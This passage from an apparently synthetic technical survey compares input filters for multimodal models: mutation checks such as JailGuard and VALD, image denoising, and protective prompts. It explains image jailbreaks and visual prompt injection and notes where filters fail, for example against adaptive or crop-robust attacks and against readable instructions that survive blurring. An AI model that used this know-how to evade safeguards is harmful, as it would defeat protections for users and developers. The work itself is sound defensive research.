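# Filtering the inputs of multimodal models: mutation checks, image denoising and protective prompts compared

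## How images can be used to attack a model, and where an input filter acts

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input. People use these models to ask about photographs and charts, read scanned documents and, increasingly, operate websites from screenshots. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but a request made through an image can sometimes succeed where the same request in writing would fail. Input filters are defences that leave the model unchanged and instead check, alter or add to its input before the user gets a final answer. They include the mutation check, which runs the model on several altered copies of an input and flags the input if the answers disagree; denoising, which cleans the image; and the protective prompt, which is added text telling the model to watch for harmful requests or hidden instructions.

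### From pixels to tokens

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. Images must also be converted into vectors. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical three-part design. A vision encoder computes features for small patches of the image. A small network called a merger (a connector or projector in other designs) compresses each 2×2 block of features into one "visual token", a vector of the length the language model takes as input. The language model processes these tokens alongside the text.

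Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, then reduces these 4,096 patches to 256 visual tokens by averaging, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the context the same way word vectors do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

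This design doesn't mark which vectors are instructions and which are data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sees this weakness behind many attacks on language models in general. Pixel values also vary almost continuously, so an attacker with access to the model can compute which way to nudge each one. Words can't be adjusted gradually like this, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still found such gradient-based attacks unreliable on text, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways.

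### Why safety training can miss the image

Many multimodal models start from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests in text. Developers then attach a vision encoder and train the combined model to interpret images. NIST uses the term "mismatched generalization" for the general hazard that an input can fall outside what the safety training covered but within what the model can understand. A photograph of a harmful written request can be such an input, because the model has had a lot of practice reading text in images but perhaps very little practice refusing harmful requests presented that way.

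Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, measured the gap using 972 samples from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark. Each sample had a text-only version and a text-and-image version with the same meaning, and the researchers counted how often models refused the harmful ones.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused as text and image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
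| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The team had two commercial models compare the paired harmful prompts to check whether the picture had just made the request vaguer. One judged the intent to be the same in 97% of cases, and the other in 98%.

They also examined the internal vectors of the four open models. In each model, refusal is associated with one direction, and the model refuses when an input's vectors lie past a certain threshold along it. They located this direction using text-only requests, then pushed the internal vectors of 50 harmless image inputs per model along it. With this push, the models refused between 68% and 92% of the harmless inputs, while pushes of equal size in the opposite direction or at right angles produced refusals in at most 18% of cases. The refusal mechanism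 therefore still works when an image is present, but most harmful inputs with images fall short of the threshold. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the harmful text requests lay beyond it, compared with 43% of the image versions.

Other tests show no such gap. In *MUSE* (2026), which put 200 harmful requests to each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of them as text and 96% as images, and Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% and 96%. Gemini 3 Flash refused nearly all the image requests in this study but under half in the other. The most likely reason is that *MUSE* drew on two collections of openly harmful requests, whereas an image in MM-SafetyBench can carry part of the meaning. The difference between text and image attacks also varies by model. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that GPT-5's responses were more severely harmful under attacks with images than under text-only attacks, while those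 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Pixtral Large were less so.

*Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, a newer design, as natively trained on mixed text, images and video. That removes one cause of the gap, but such a model would still need refusal examples in image form.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. The attacker is the user, and the party whose wishes they override is the developer. Prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content the model reads, which diverts it from its user's task. In that case the user is honest and is often the victim, and the attacker is a third party who controls a web page, a document or an image that the model will take in. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, because it also recognises a direct form in which users try to override the developer's instructions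 themselves. Nasr and colleagues use the plain term for the third-party case.)

The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters for filtering because the attacker controls different parts of the input. A jailbreaker writes all of it, whereas an injector usually controls only the image or part of the screen, so a defence can still trust the user's typed request and check the model's behaviour against it. A jailbreak also ends in an answer that a reader can recognise as harmful, while an injection may end in one ordinary-looking click. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses test pages designed around that possibility. Their pop-ups resemble routine sign-in or verification notices, and the address behind the button does not appear in the screenshot, so a filter that sees only the screenshot has no evidence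 of an attack.

### Three kinds of attack

**Perturbation attacks** change an image's pixels, often invisibly, to steer the model's answer. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, give the standard definition for image classifiers. Given an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the model's error *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to a limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε on the size of the change. An attack with ε at only 1/255 of the brightness range cut the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, from 83.9% to 0.7% on a set of food photographs.

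An attacker can aim to make a text-generating model produce particular words instead of just any mistake. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a search for the altered image *I*′ that minimises −Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *I*′, *T*), meaning the permitted image that makes a chosen reply *y* most probable given the accompanying text *T*. The search needs the model's gradients, and hence its weights. An attacker without them can run the search on a similar model and hope that the resulting image also works on the target. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this method among the typical visual jailbreaks.

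**Text-in-image attacks** put readable words in an image to get a request or instruction past the model's safeguards. They exploit the assumption that harmful language arrives as typed text, and need no gradients or invisible changes. A filter that keeps a picture legible tends to keep the words legible too. Jia and colleagues tested one such attack, FigStep, on models from 2025. Its success rate was 4.2% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 51.3% on the open model GLM-4.1V.

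**Split-intent attacks** spread or encode a harmful request across text and image so that neither part looks harmful alone, so inspecting each part separately is not enough. MML, the encoding attack in the same benchmark, succeeded in 7.5% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, 15.3% on GPT-5 and about half on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus. The 0.3% success rate on DeepSeek-VL2 is weak evidence of safety, because the model's answers scored 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the request and it had probably failed to decode it.

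Not all attacks fit these categories. Some shuffle an image or crowd it with distracting pictures, and others optimise the image and the text together. Because such joint attacks exist, NIST doubts any defence that considers changes to only the image or only the text.

### Where the three filters act

The three defenses act on a request at different stages. Denoising acts first, on the image's pixels, before the vision encoder turns them into vectors. Several versions use diffusion models, which are image generators built to remove noise. A protective prompt, such as a self-reminder to answer responsibly, is text in the input that the language model reads together with the request. A mutation check, such as the one in the system JailGuard, acts last, before the user receives the answer.

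Mutation checks, image denoising and protective prompts all depend on whoever runs the service to apply them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out, as Zhang and colleagues object in *MMAligner*, so these defences can protect a hosted product but not published weights.

### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which may include the model's probability scores. A white-box attacker has full access, including to weights and gradients. NIST uses "grey-box" for any state of knowledge in between. For input filters, the most important case is an attacker who knows the model but not the filter.

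An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. NIST treats this as part of white-box testing, but an attacker can know the defence without having full access to the model. In the web-agent benchmark, the adaptive attacker of Zhang and colleagues knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but has no access to weights or gradients and gets at most ten rounds of queries. Conversely, a researcher may compute a perturbation with full access to a model and only afterwards place a filter in front of the model. This test is grey-box, not worst-case, because the attack did not take the filter into account.

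Security researchers assume a knowledgeable attacker on principle: a defence should hold even when its workings are public. For published filters they often are.

### What the tests measure

The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that get the result the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on who judges success, and how. Jia and colleagues require an answer to be harmful, to address the request and to contain enough detail to be useful. By that standard, five white-box attacks on an older model, MiniGPT-4, succeeded in between 15% and 63% of attempts. Lack of detail in the answers lowered these rates the most. The success rate can also be lower than the share of requests the model doesn't refuse. In *MUSE*, GPT-4o refused only 71% of the requests given as images, but none of its valid answers complied in full.

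Defences that flag inputs need further measures. Recall is the share of attack inputs that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, and it depends on how common attacks are. If *r* is recall, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the proportion of attacks among all inputs, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

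A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate has a precision of about 95% on a test set that is half attacks. On a service where one request in a thousand is an attack, its precision falls below 2%, and nearly all the users it stops are innocent. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment.

A defence's clean accuracy loss is how much it lowers accuracy on inputs that nobody attacked. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, a method called TTC alters each incoming image to counteract a possible attack. It raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked food photographs from 0.7% to 57.8% and lowered it on clean ones from 83.9% to 82.2%, a loss of 1.7 percentage points. TeCoA, which retrains the model instead, lowered accuracy on the same clean photographs by 53.9 points.

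### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers' own tests can show that a filter works on the attacks its designers had in mind. Results from different developers are hard to compare because, according to NIST, papers in this field rarely share assumptions and methods. Independent benchmarks address this by running several defences against the same attacks and using the same judge. Other measurements cover how much delay and computation a filter adds for honest users, and how often it wrongly blocks their requests. Tests on commercial models and agents show whether laboratory results carry over to products, though an outsider often cannot tell which other safeguards were running.

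Formal guarantees can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but only under stated conditions. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, examined several such guarantees for text filters. One holds only if a limited number of character changes would break the attack. A fluent request whose harm lies in its meaning does not meet that condition, so the guarantee does not cover it.

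Most published figures come from attacks collected before the defence existed. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. Pratap and colleagues used public jailbreaks that targeted no particular defence for this reason, since a filter that fails against them is unlikely to withstand an attacker who studies it. A defence that passes may still fail against attacks tailored to it. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had looked among the strongest on fixed injections let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

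Those two studies concern text, but results were similar for screenshots in the web-agent benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Even an adaptive test can only prove that a way through exists and can't rule one out, because an attack that failed might have succeeded with another round.

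## Mutation checks: comparing the answers to altered copies

Mutation checks work because attacks are fragile. An attacker usually finds a working image by a long search over pixel values, or builds a prompt from an elaborate template, and a small random change will often break either one. An ordinary question about an ordinary photograph should get much the same answer after a little blurring or rotation. Strong disagreement among the answers to the altered copies is therefore a sign of an attack, and the defender doesn't need to know which attack it is or what kind of harm the attacker intends.

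*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector of the same name built on this idea. It handles text and images, covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, and needs only the model's answers, so it also works with a model whose weights are secret.

### How JailGuard decides

1. JailGuard makes *N* altered copies of the input, each changed slightly and at random. The default is *N* = 8.
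2. The protected model answers every copy.
3. A small language-processing tool turns each answer into a vector *V*ᵢ. It looks up a vector for every word in the answer and takes the mean.
4. JailGuard computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:
   *S*ᵢⱼ = (*V*ᵢ · *V*ⱼ) / (‖*V*ᵢ‖ ‖*V*ⱼ‖).
5. It rescales each row of this *N* × *N* matrix to sum to 1:
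   *Q*ᵢ(*k*) = *S*ᵢₖ / Σₘ *S*ᵢₘ.
   Row *i* now describes how answer *i* relates to the whole set of answers, and it has the form of a probability distribution (provided no similarity is negative).
6. It computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between every two rows. This is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they are identical:
   *D*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) log(*Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*)).
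7. It flags the input if any *D*ᵢⱼ reaches a threshold θ, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

JailGuard also flags an input if every answer contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", regardless of how much the answers diverge. Eight refusals closely resemble each other, so without this rule an attack that failed on all eight copies would look like a harmless question, even though the unaltered original might still succeed.

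The refusal rule was not enough on its own. When Zhang and colleagues kept the altered copies of their text inputs but replaced the divergence test with a search for refusal phrases, recall fell from 86% to about 41%. Many successful injections produce a harmless answer, and when an alteration breaks the injection, the model returns to its proper task. Neither answer contains a refusal phrase, but their content differs, so the divergence test can still detect the attack.

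Other details matter less. On a sample of 1,000 text inputs, using either of two larger tools to turn answers into vectors changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points. Replacing the KL divergence with the mean squared difference between rows lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.2% and made the result more sensitive to the exact threshold.

Which model answers the copies matters more. A model much weaker than the protected one answers complicated prompts erratically, which causes false alarms. GPT-4o, which is stronger than the protected model, improved detection by 2% to 13% on 100 text attacks, depending on the type of alteration, but cost more than twice as much. The paper recommends using the protected model itself to answer the copies.

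### An example with three answers

Suppose there are only three copies. On the first two the attack still works, and the model gives nearly the same diverted answer, with a similarity of 0.95. On the third the attack breaks and the model describes the picture, so answer 3 has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others. The rows of the similarity matrix are

(1, 0.95, 0.5), (0.95, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1).

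They sum to 2.45, 2.45 and 2. Dividing each row by its sum gives

*Q*₁ = (0.408, 0.388, 0.204), *Q*₂ = (0.388, 0.408, 0.204), *Q*₃ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

The first two rows are almost equal, and with natural logarithms their divergence is about 0.001. For answers 1 and 3,

*D*₁₃ = 0.408 log(0.408/0.25) + 0.388 log(0.388/0.25) + 0.204 log(0.204/0.5) ≈ 0.200 + 0.170 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the other direction, *D*₃₁, is about 0.22. Both are far above 0.025, so JailGuard flags the image. If answer 3 had a similarity of 0.8 to the others instead of 0.5, the largest divergence would be about 0.02 and the image would pass.

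JailGuard uses the largest value in the matrix, not the average, so a single altered copy that breaks the attack can be enough to flag the input. With eight answers, seven alike and one odd, the same similarities give a largest divergence of about 0.12. The check can therefore catch attacks that survive most alterations, but one oddly worded answer out of eight can also block a harmless request.

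### Ten ways to alter an image

JailGuard produces the altered copies of an image with ten operations called mutators. Zhang and colleagues tested each mutator alone, and then a mixture of them, on 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the recall and precision they published.

| Mutator | What it does | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
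| Horizontal flip | mirrors left and right | 78.0% | 19.3% | 79.6% |
| Vertical flip | mirrors top and bottom | 80.0% | 18.3% | 81.0% |
| Rotation | turns the image by 0 to 180 degrees | 77.3% | 17.8% | 80.2% |
| Crop and resize | cuts out a part and rescales it | 72.5% | 18.7% | 77.8% |
| Mask | covers a small random area in black | 77.8% | 20.5% | 78.8% |
| Solarisation | inverts pixel values above a threshold | 78.3% | 22.7% | 77.7% |
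| Greyscale | removes colour | 76.8% | 16.0% | 81.1% |
| Gaussian blur | softens fine detail | 76.3% | 18.3% | 79.5% |
| Colour jitter | shifts brightness and hue | 76.5% | 22.8% | 76.9% |
| Posterisation | reduces the number of colour levels | 75.8% | 18.3% | 79.3% |
| Default mix | rotation, blur or posterisation | 88.3% | 20.7% | 82.9% |

Some of these changes alter the right answer as well as the attack. A horizontal flip changes which person stands on the left, and greyscale makes a question about the colour of a car unanswerable. A mutator has to disturb attacks more than it disturbs harmless questions, and the ten mutators are surprisingly close in accuracy, ranging from 76.9% to 81.1%.

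For each copy, the default mix picks rotation with probability 0.34, blur with probability 0.45 and posterisation with probability 0.21. A set of eight therefore has, on average, about 2.7 rotated copies, 3.6 blurred ones and 1.7 posterised ones. The team found these probabilities with an optimisation program, which reused the answers already collected for the single mutators and searched for the combination that best separated attacks from harmless inputs. The most accurate single mutator was greyscale, which is not in the mix. Compared with greyscale, the mix caught 46 more attacks out of 400 but also stopped 28 more harmless inputs out of 600.

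Eight mutators alter text. Most insert, delete or replace characters or words, and one translates the prompt into a random language and back (back-translation). Two focus on the sentences with the most frequently repeated words, because jailbreak templates tend to repeat the name and rules of an invented character. The default text mix combines one of these two (probability 0.52) with random punctuation and back-translation (0.24 each). On 4,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts, it reached 86.1% accuracy, 86.1% recall and 80.6% precision.

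### The image test on MiniGPT-4

The image results come from MiniGPT-4, a very old open model. Half of the 400 attacks were perturbation attacks, and the other half were text-in-image attacks from MM-SafetyBench, with the text printed on either a blank background or a generated picture. The team kept only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended model, so recall covers only those.

With the default mix, JailGuard caught 353 of the 400 attacks (88.25% recall) but also flagged 124 of the 600 harmless inputs, about one in five, which gave it a precision of 74.00%. The self-reminder, a protective prompt, caught only 10.5% of the attacks. Its accuracy was 61.5%, barely better than the 60% that a detector would score on this collection by letting everything through. The best competitor, ECSO, asks the multimodal model itself whether content is harmful, and it caught 34% of the attacks.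 Both alternatives flagged far fewer harmless inputs than JailGuard, just under 5%.

The comparison with the self-reminder is weak evidence about protective prompts in general. Such a prompt relies entirely on the model's own ability to recognise and refuse harm, and Zhang and colleagues chose attacks known to get past this model's refusals. A model with better safety training could respond quite differently to the same reminder. They also had to infer detection from refusal phrases in the answer, since a self-reminder doesn't flag anything.

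JailGuard's reported results are probably somewhat better than it would achieve on new inputs. The team chose the threshold and the mix of mutators on a random 70% of the data, then reported results on the whole collection, so most of the test inputs had already influenced the settings. The size of the effect is unknown because the paper gives no separate result for the remaining 30%. The settings clearly matter. On text, using the same three mutators with arbitrary probabilities lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and using an arbitrary set of mutators lowered it by 7.0. The harmless images also came from data used to train LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. A model may well answer familiar material more consistently than new photographs, in which case real users would see more false alarms than the test results suggest. The paper advises anyone deploying JailGuard to retune it for their own model.

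### Which inputs it gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors of the default mix into two groups. The larger group consists of inputs that JailGuard would have classified correctly using just one mutator from the mix. For example, a harmless photograph might get eight similar answers if all the copies are blurred, but quite different ones if some are blurred and others are upside down. If JailGuard always used the right mutator, its accuracy on images would rise to 98.2%, or 18 errors in 1,000 inputs compared with 171 for the default mix. But there is no obvious way to choose the right mutator before knowing whether the input is an attack, so this figure shows where the errors come from and isn't a realistic target.

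The smaller group stays wrong with every mutator in the mix, and it has two main sources. Some harmless requests are open-ended. A request to suggest names for a group chat will produce a different list each time, even with no alteration at all, and JailGuard can't tell that kind of variation from a broken attack. Closed questions can cause the same trouble when the wording varies enough. Asked whether Antarctica is at the North or the South Pole, the model gave the same correct fact for most copies but sometimes phrased it very differently, and the divergence reached 0.11. (More copies make such an accident more likely.)

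The other source is mild attacks. One text example asks for help with a story in which a character has to move valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The request is close to the boundary of what the model would refuse, so the model treats it as ordinary fiction and answers every copy in much the same way, which keeps the differences below the threshold. JailGuard measures how stable the answers are without checking whether they are harmful. The same limitation should apply to any attack that works reliably, including an instruction in letters large enough to stay readable after blurring.

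Alarming words alone do not trigger the check. Some competing detectors flagged a request for code imitating a "fake chatbot", but JailGuard's divergences stayed between 0.002 and 0.013. A harmless request that a cautious model sometimes refuses is more of a problem, because a mixture of refusals and answers looks like an attack disrupted by the alterations, and unanimous refusals trigger the extra rule.

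### A rerun on a newer model

In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) compared JailGuard with their own detector. They kept JailGuard's eight copies and published thresholds but used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer them. JailGuard performed much worse than it had on MiniGPT-4.

| Input | Source | Missed attacks | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in images | FigStep | 61% | – |
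| Injections in screenshots | VPI-Bench | 44% | – |
| Injections printed as images | Astra | 42% | – |
| Harmless image questions | HallusionBench and related sets | – | 7% |
| Harmless image questions | LLaVA-Bench | – | 13% |
| Harmless image questions | MM-Vet | – | 20% |

JailGuard detected about half of the 646 image attacks. On text, it missed 12% of the jailbreaks but 80% of the injections, a serious weakness for a detector meant to cover both.

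The rerun doesn't prove that the method fails on newer models. Azov and colleagues tuned most of the other detectors on validation data but left JailGuard at thresholds chosen for GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, and a newer model may vary its wording more or less than those did. The test also counted every sampled attack, including any that Gemini would have ignored. If the model ignores an injection on all eight copies, its answers agree and the check reports nothing. This counts as a miss even though the user isn't harmed. Still, the image attacks in this set all rely on readable content, whereas half of those in the original test relied on delicate pixel patterns. If JailGuard depends on attacks being fragile, its recall should drop on this set.

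### Using the copies to correct the answer

Flagging an input leaves an honest user without an answer. Other methods instead use the altered copies to recover a good answer. SmoothVLM, for example, takes a majority vote over the answers to altered images. Voting can make answers worse for images that nobody attacked, because an altered image often shows less than the original. If most crops of a street scene leave out the bus, the majority answer will leave it out too.

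*Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses cropped images, but without a vote. Its method, defence through partial-perception supervision (DPS), first gets answers from a model given only part of the image, then passes them to a model given the whole image to guide its final response. The first model is the weaker of the two because it has less information, but its answers can still help because cropping has often disrupted the attack.

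DPS relies on the model reacting differently to this advice for clean and attacked images. With a clean image, the model should keep its answer, even when a crop missed something. With an attacked image, it tends to be less sure of its answer and to accept the description from the crop instead. Zhou and colleagues report that the method cut the average attack success rate by 76.3%. Unlike JailGuard, DPS has no divergence threshold and doesn't reject the request. It depends on how well the model weighs two conflicting accounts, and a model that does this badly could abandon a correct answer or keep one planted by the attacker.

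Outside results vary widely by model. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), the attack success rate with DPS in place ranged from 0% on BLIP-2 to 82.5% on a version of MiniGPT-4 for which the attackers had optimised their images.

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, raise the same concern about dependence on a strong model. They also object that DPS does all its extra work on every image, although most images in practice are clean. Their alternative, VALD, has a cheap first test that lets most clean images skip the rest. It makes *K* = 10 altered versions *T*ₖ(*x*) of the image *x* by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression. The model's vision encoder turns the original and each version into a vector *z*, and the image counts as clean if

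(1/*K*) Σₖ sim(*z*(*x*), *z*(*T*ₖ(*x*))) ≥ τ.

This mutation check uses the encoder's output, before the model generates any text. Open-ended questions can't cause false alarms at this stage because the check doesn't use the question. Setting the threshold τ requires no examples of attacks, since the team chose it so that 95% of clean images pass.

If an image fails this test, the model answers a short prompt to describe the original and all ten versions, and VALD applies JailGuard's divergence calculation to the eleven answers. This second test clears only about another 1% of clean images. For images that neither test clears, a larger language model receives the descriptions but not the image, and writes one description from the details that several of them share. DPS, by contrast, requires the model that makes the final decision to process the image again.

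On three small multimodal models, VALD detected between 91.2% and 99.9% of attacked images and passed between 93.0% and 96.0% of clean ones. It also restored most of the accuracy that the descriptions had lost, as measured by their similarity in meaning to captions written by people. Under one attack, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 0.722 to 0.268 without a defence, and VALD brought it back to 0.716. Most of the attacks it missed had barely changed the description.

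These numbers look far better than JailGuard's, but the task was easier in one respect, because all three attacks were perturbations meant to make the model describe the wrong scene. The evaluation included no jailbreaks or readable text. A photograph with an instruction printed across it would probably give similar encoder vectors before and after light blurring, and so pass the first test as clean.

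The choice of alterations strongly affected the results even for perturbations. One of the three attacks, M-Attack, builds cropping into the search for its perturbation, so the perturbation still works after a crop. When VALD used only crops, LLaVA's score under M-Attack was 0.359, the same as with no defence. Blurring alone raised it to 0.707, and the full mixture of alterations raised it to 0.673. The mixture did slightly worse than the best single choice here, but the defender doesn't know in advance which alteration an attacker has prepared for. This result also suggests a risk for DPS, since a crop that still carries the attack would lead to bad advice for the model.

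The model's answers to different versions can also agree and be wrong for reasons unrelated to any surviving attack. Given a heavily degraded photograph of two motorcycles, the model reported a third motorcycle in most of the altered versions, and the combined description confidently stated that there were three.

### Response profiles

A detector from October 2026 does without generated answers altogether. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with 70 fixed, general text prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They use models of the same type as CLIP, which place images and captions in a shared vector space. If *z*(*x*) is the image's vector and the rows of the matrix *Z* are the vectors of the 70 prompts, all scaled to length 1, then

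*s*(*x*) = *Z z*(*x*)

lists the similarity of the image to every prompt. An attack may leave the model's top choice looking perfectly confident and still distort this longer list.

The detector condenses the list, together with a few related measurements, into 43 numbers. Twenty-eight of them describe the seven categories, with four statistics each: total positive similarity, mean, spread and maximum. Several of the others use a graph that links prompts with similar meanings. One is the energy

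*E* = *s*ᵀ*Ls* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)²,

where *L* is a matrix derived from the graph, *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between prompts *i* and *j*, and the sum counts each linked pair once. Related prompts should respond alike to a normal photograph, which keeps *E* low. An attack that drags an image towards one wrong label may raise the response to one prompt without raising its neighbours. Two further numbers measure how far the strongest categories lie from their usual values on clean images, taking into account how those values normally vary together.

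Only two of the detector's 43 measurements come from altering the image. The detector makes three versions with small shifts, mild blur or slight changes in contrast, and records how much the image vector and the list of similarities change. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, the category features alone (the 28 statistics and two measures of how concentrated the response is on a few categories) caught 74.1% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. Adding the two stability measurements raised that to 88.3%, a larger gain than from any other single addition, and the full set reached 92.9%.

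A small neural network then uses the 43 numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked, unlike JailGuard and VALD, whose decision rules need a threshold but no trained classifier. Training needs examples of attacks, so the classifier might recognise only the kinds it was trained on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it on images from one common gradient attack, PGD, and tested it on four others. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one; guessing would give 50%. The results were between 90.1% and 99.8%, compared with 91.0% to nearly 100% when they trained a separate detector for each attack.

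Scores were much lower when the attacks took the detector into account, averaging 79.3% across three types of attack on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on a second image set, STL-10. Four detectors that measure distances between image vectors did worse, averaging between 64.8% and 75.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet with one of the three encoders, however, the model's own confidence in its top label was a better signal than the profile for four of the five attacks. That confidence score was close to useless against some attacks on STL-10, where the profile stayed reliable.

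All these tests used models that match an image to a label, and none involved a jailbreak, words printed in a picture or a model that writes answers. Response profiles avoid JailGuard's trouble with varied wording because there is no wording to compare, but for the same reason they can't detect when a clear, undistorted image has led a model to do something its user never asked for.

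## Denoising: cleaning the image before the model sees it

Denoising, also called purification, alters the image so that the attack stops working, and the model then responds to the cleaned version as usual. The method comes from research on image classifiers. Like the mutation check, which leaves the attacked image as it is and looks for signs of an attack in the model's answers, it relies on the fragility of perturbation attacks.

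### Simple transformations

Ordinary image processing is the least compute-intensive way to disturb a perturbation. JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. People barely notice the missing detail, but a perturbation may depend on it. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, so a slight brightening at one pixel cancels a slight darkening at the next.

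Reducing the colour depth rounds every pixel to one of a few levels. Suppose an image has 256 brightness levels per colour and a filter keeps 16 of them, spaced 17 apart. If the attacker changes a pixel by one level, rounding erases the change unless the pixel was right beside a rounding boundary, as about one pixel in 17 is. A change of 16 levels survives in about 16 cases out of 17. Rounding is therefore useful only against very faint perturbations.

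Random noise can disturb an attack because the attacker has tuned the perturbation to one exact image. Let *L* measure how far the model's answer is from the harmful answer the attacker wants. The attacker has searched for the perturbation δ that makes *L*(*x* + δ) as small as possible, so a random push η away from that point will probably make *L* larger. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, express this as

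E[*L*(*x* + δ + η)] ≥ *L*(*x* + δ) + σ²λ/2,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and λ is the smallest curvature of *L* around the attacked image. They present it as a conjecture, since it assumes that *L* curves upwards in every direction there. Even where the inequality holds, the increase may be too small to stop the attack.

Noise can also make a model less safe even when nobody has attacked the image, and blurring and compression may do the same. Wang and colleagues measured this effect of noise with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies. An automatic classifier rated the replies for six kinds of toxicity, and a reply counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on any of them. With a clean image, 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's replies were toxic. Noise with a standard deviation of 30/255 of the brightness range raised this to 44.1%. The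 same noise had less effect on two newer models, raising the figure from 36.8% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 45.4% to 46.4% for Llama 3.2 Vision.

Simple transformations work much less well against stronger attacks. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, tested JPEG-DL, a version of JPEG compression with trainable settings, on attacks that ruin image captions. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people and can exceed 100. LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 on clean photographs and 4.0 after an attack that could change each pixel by at most 2/255. JPEG-DL brought the score back to 106.4. With JPEG-DL, the score was only 77.2 at a limit of 4/255 and 5.0 at 16/255.

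Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that most of JailGuard's transformations can clean an image. Blurring, flipping and resizing are linear, so transforming *x* + δ gives the transformed image plus the transformed perturbation. This weakens or rearranges the perturbation but does not remove it.

### DiffPure: adding noise, then removing it

Diffusion models offer a way to remove a perturbation without leaving the image noisy or blurred. Developers train such a model by adding noise to clean images and having it learn to reverse the process. Once trained, it can turn a noisy picture into a plausible clean one. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this ability to protect image classifiers, in a method called DiffPure:

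1. Choose a noise level *t*\* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise).
2. Mix the attacked image *x*ₐ with random noise ε:
   *x*(*t*\*) = √α(*t*\*) · *x*ₐ + √(1 − α(*t*\*)) · ε.
   Here ε is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for every pixel value, and α(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(*s*) d*s*), where β is the rate at which noise enters. As *t* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise takes over.
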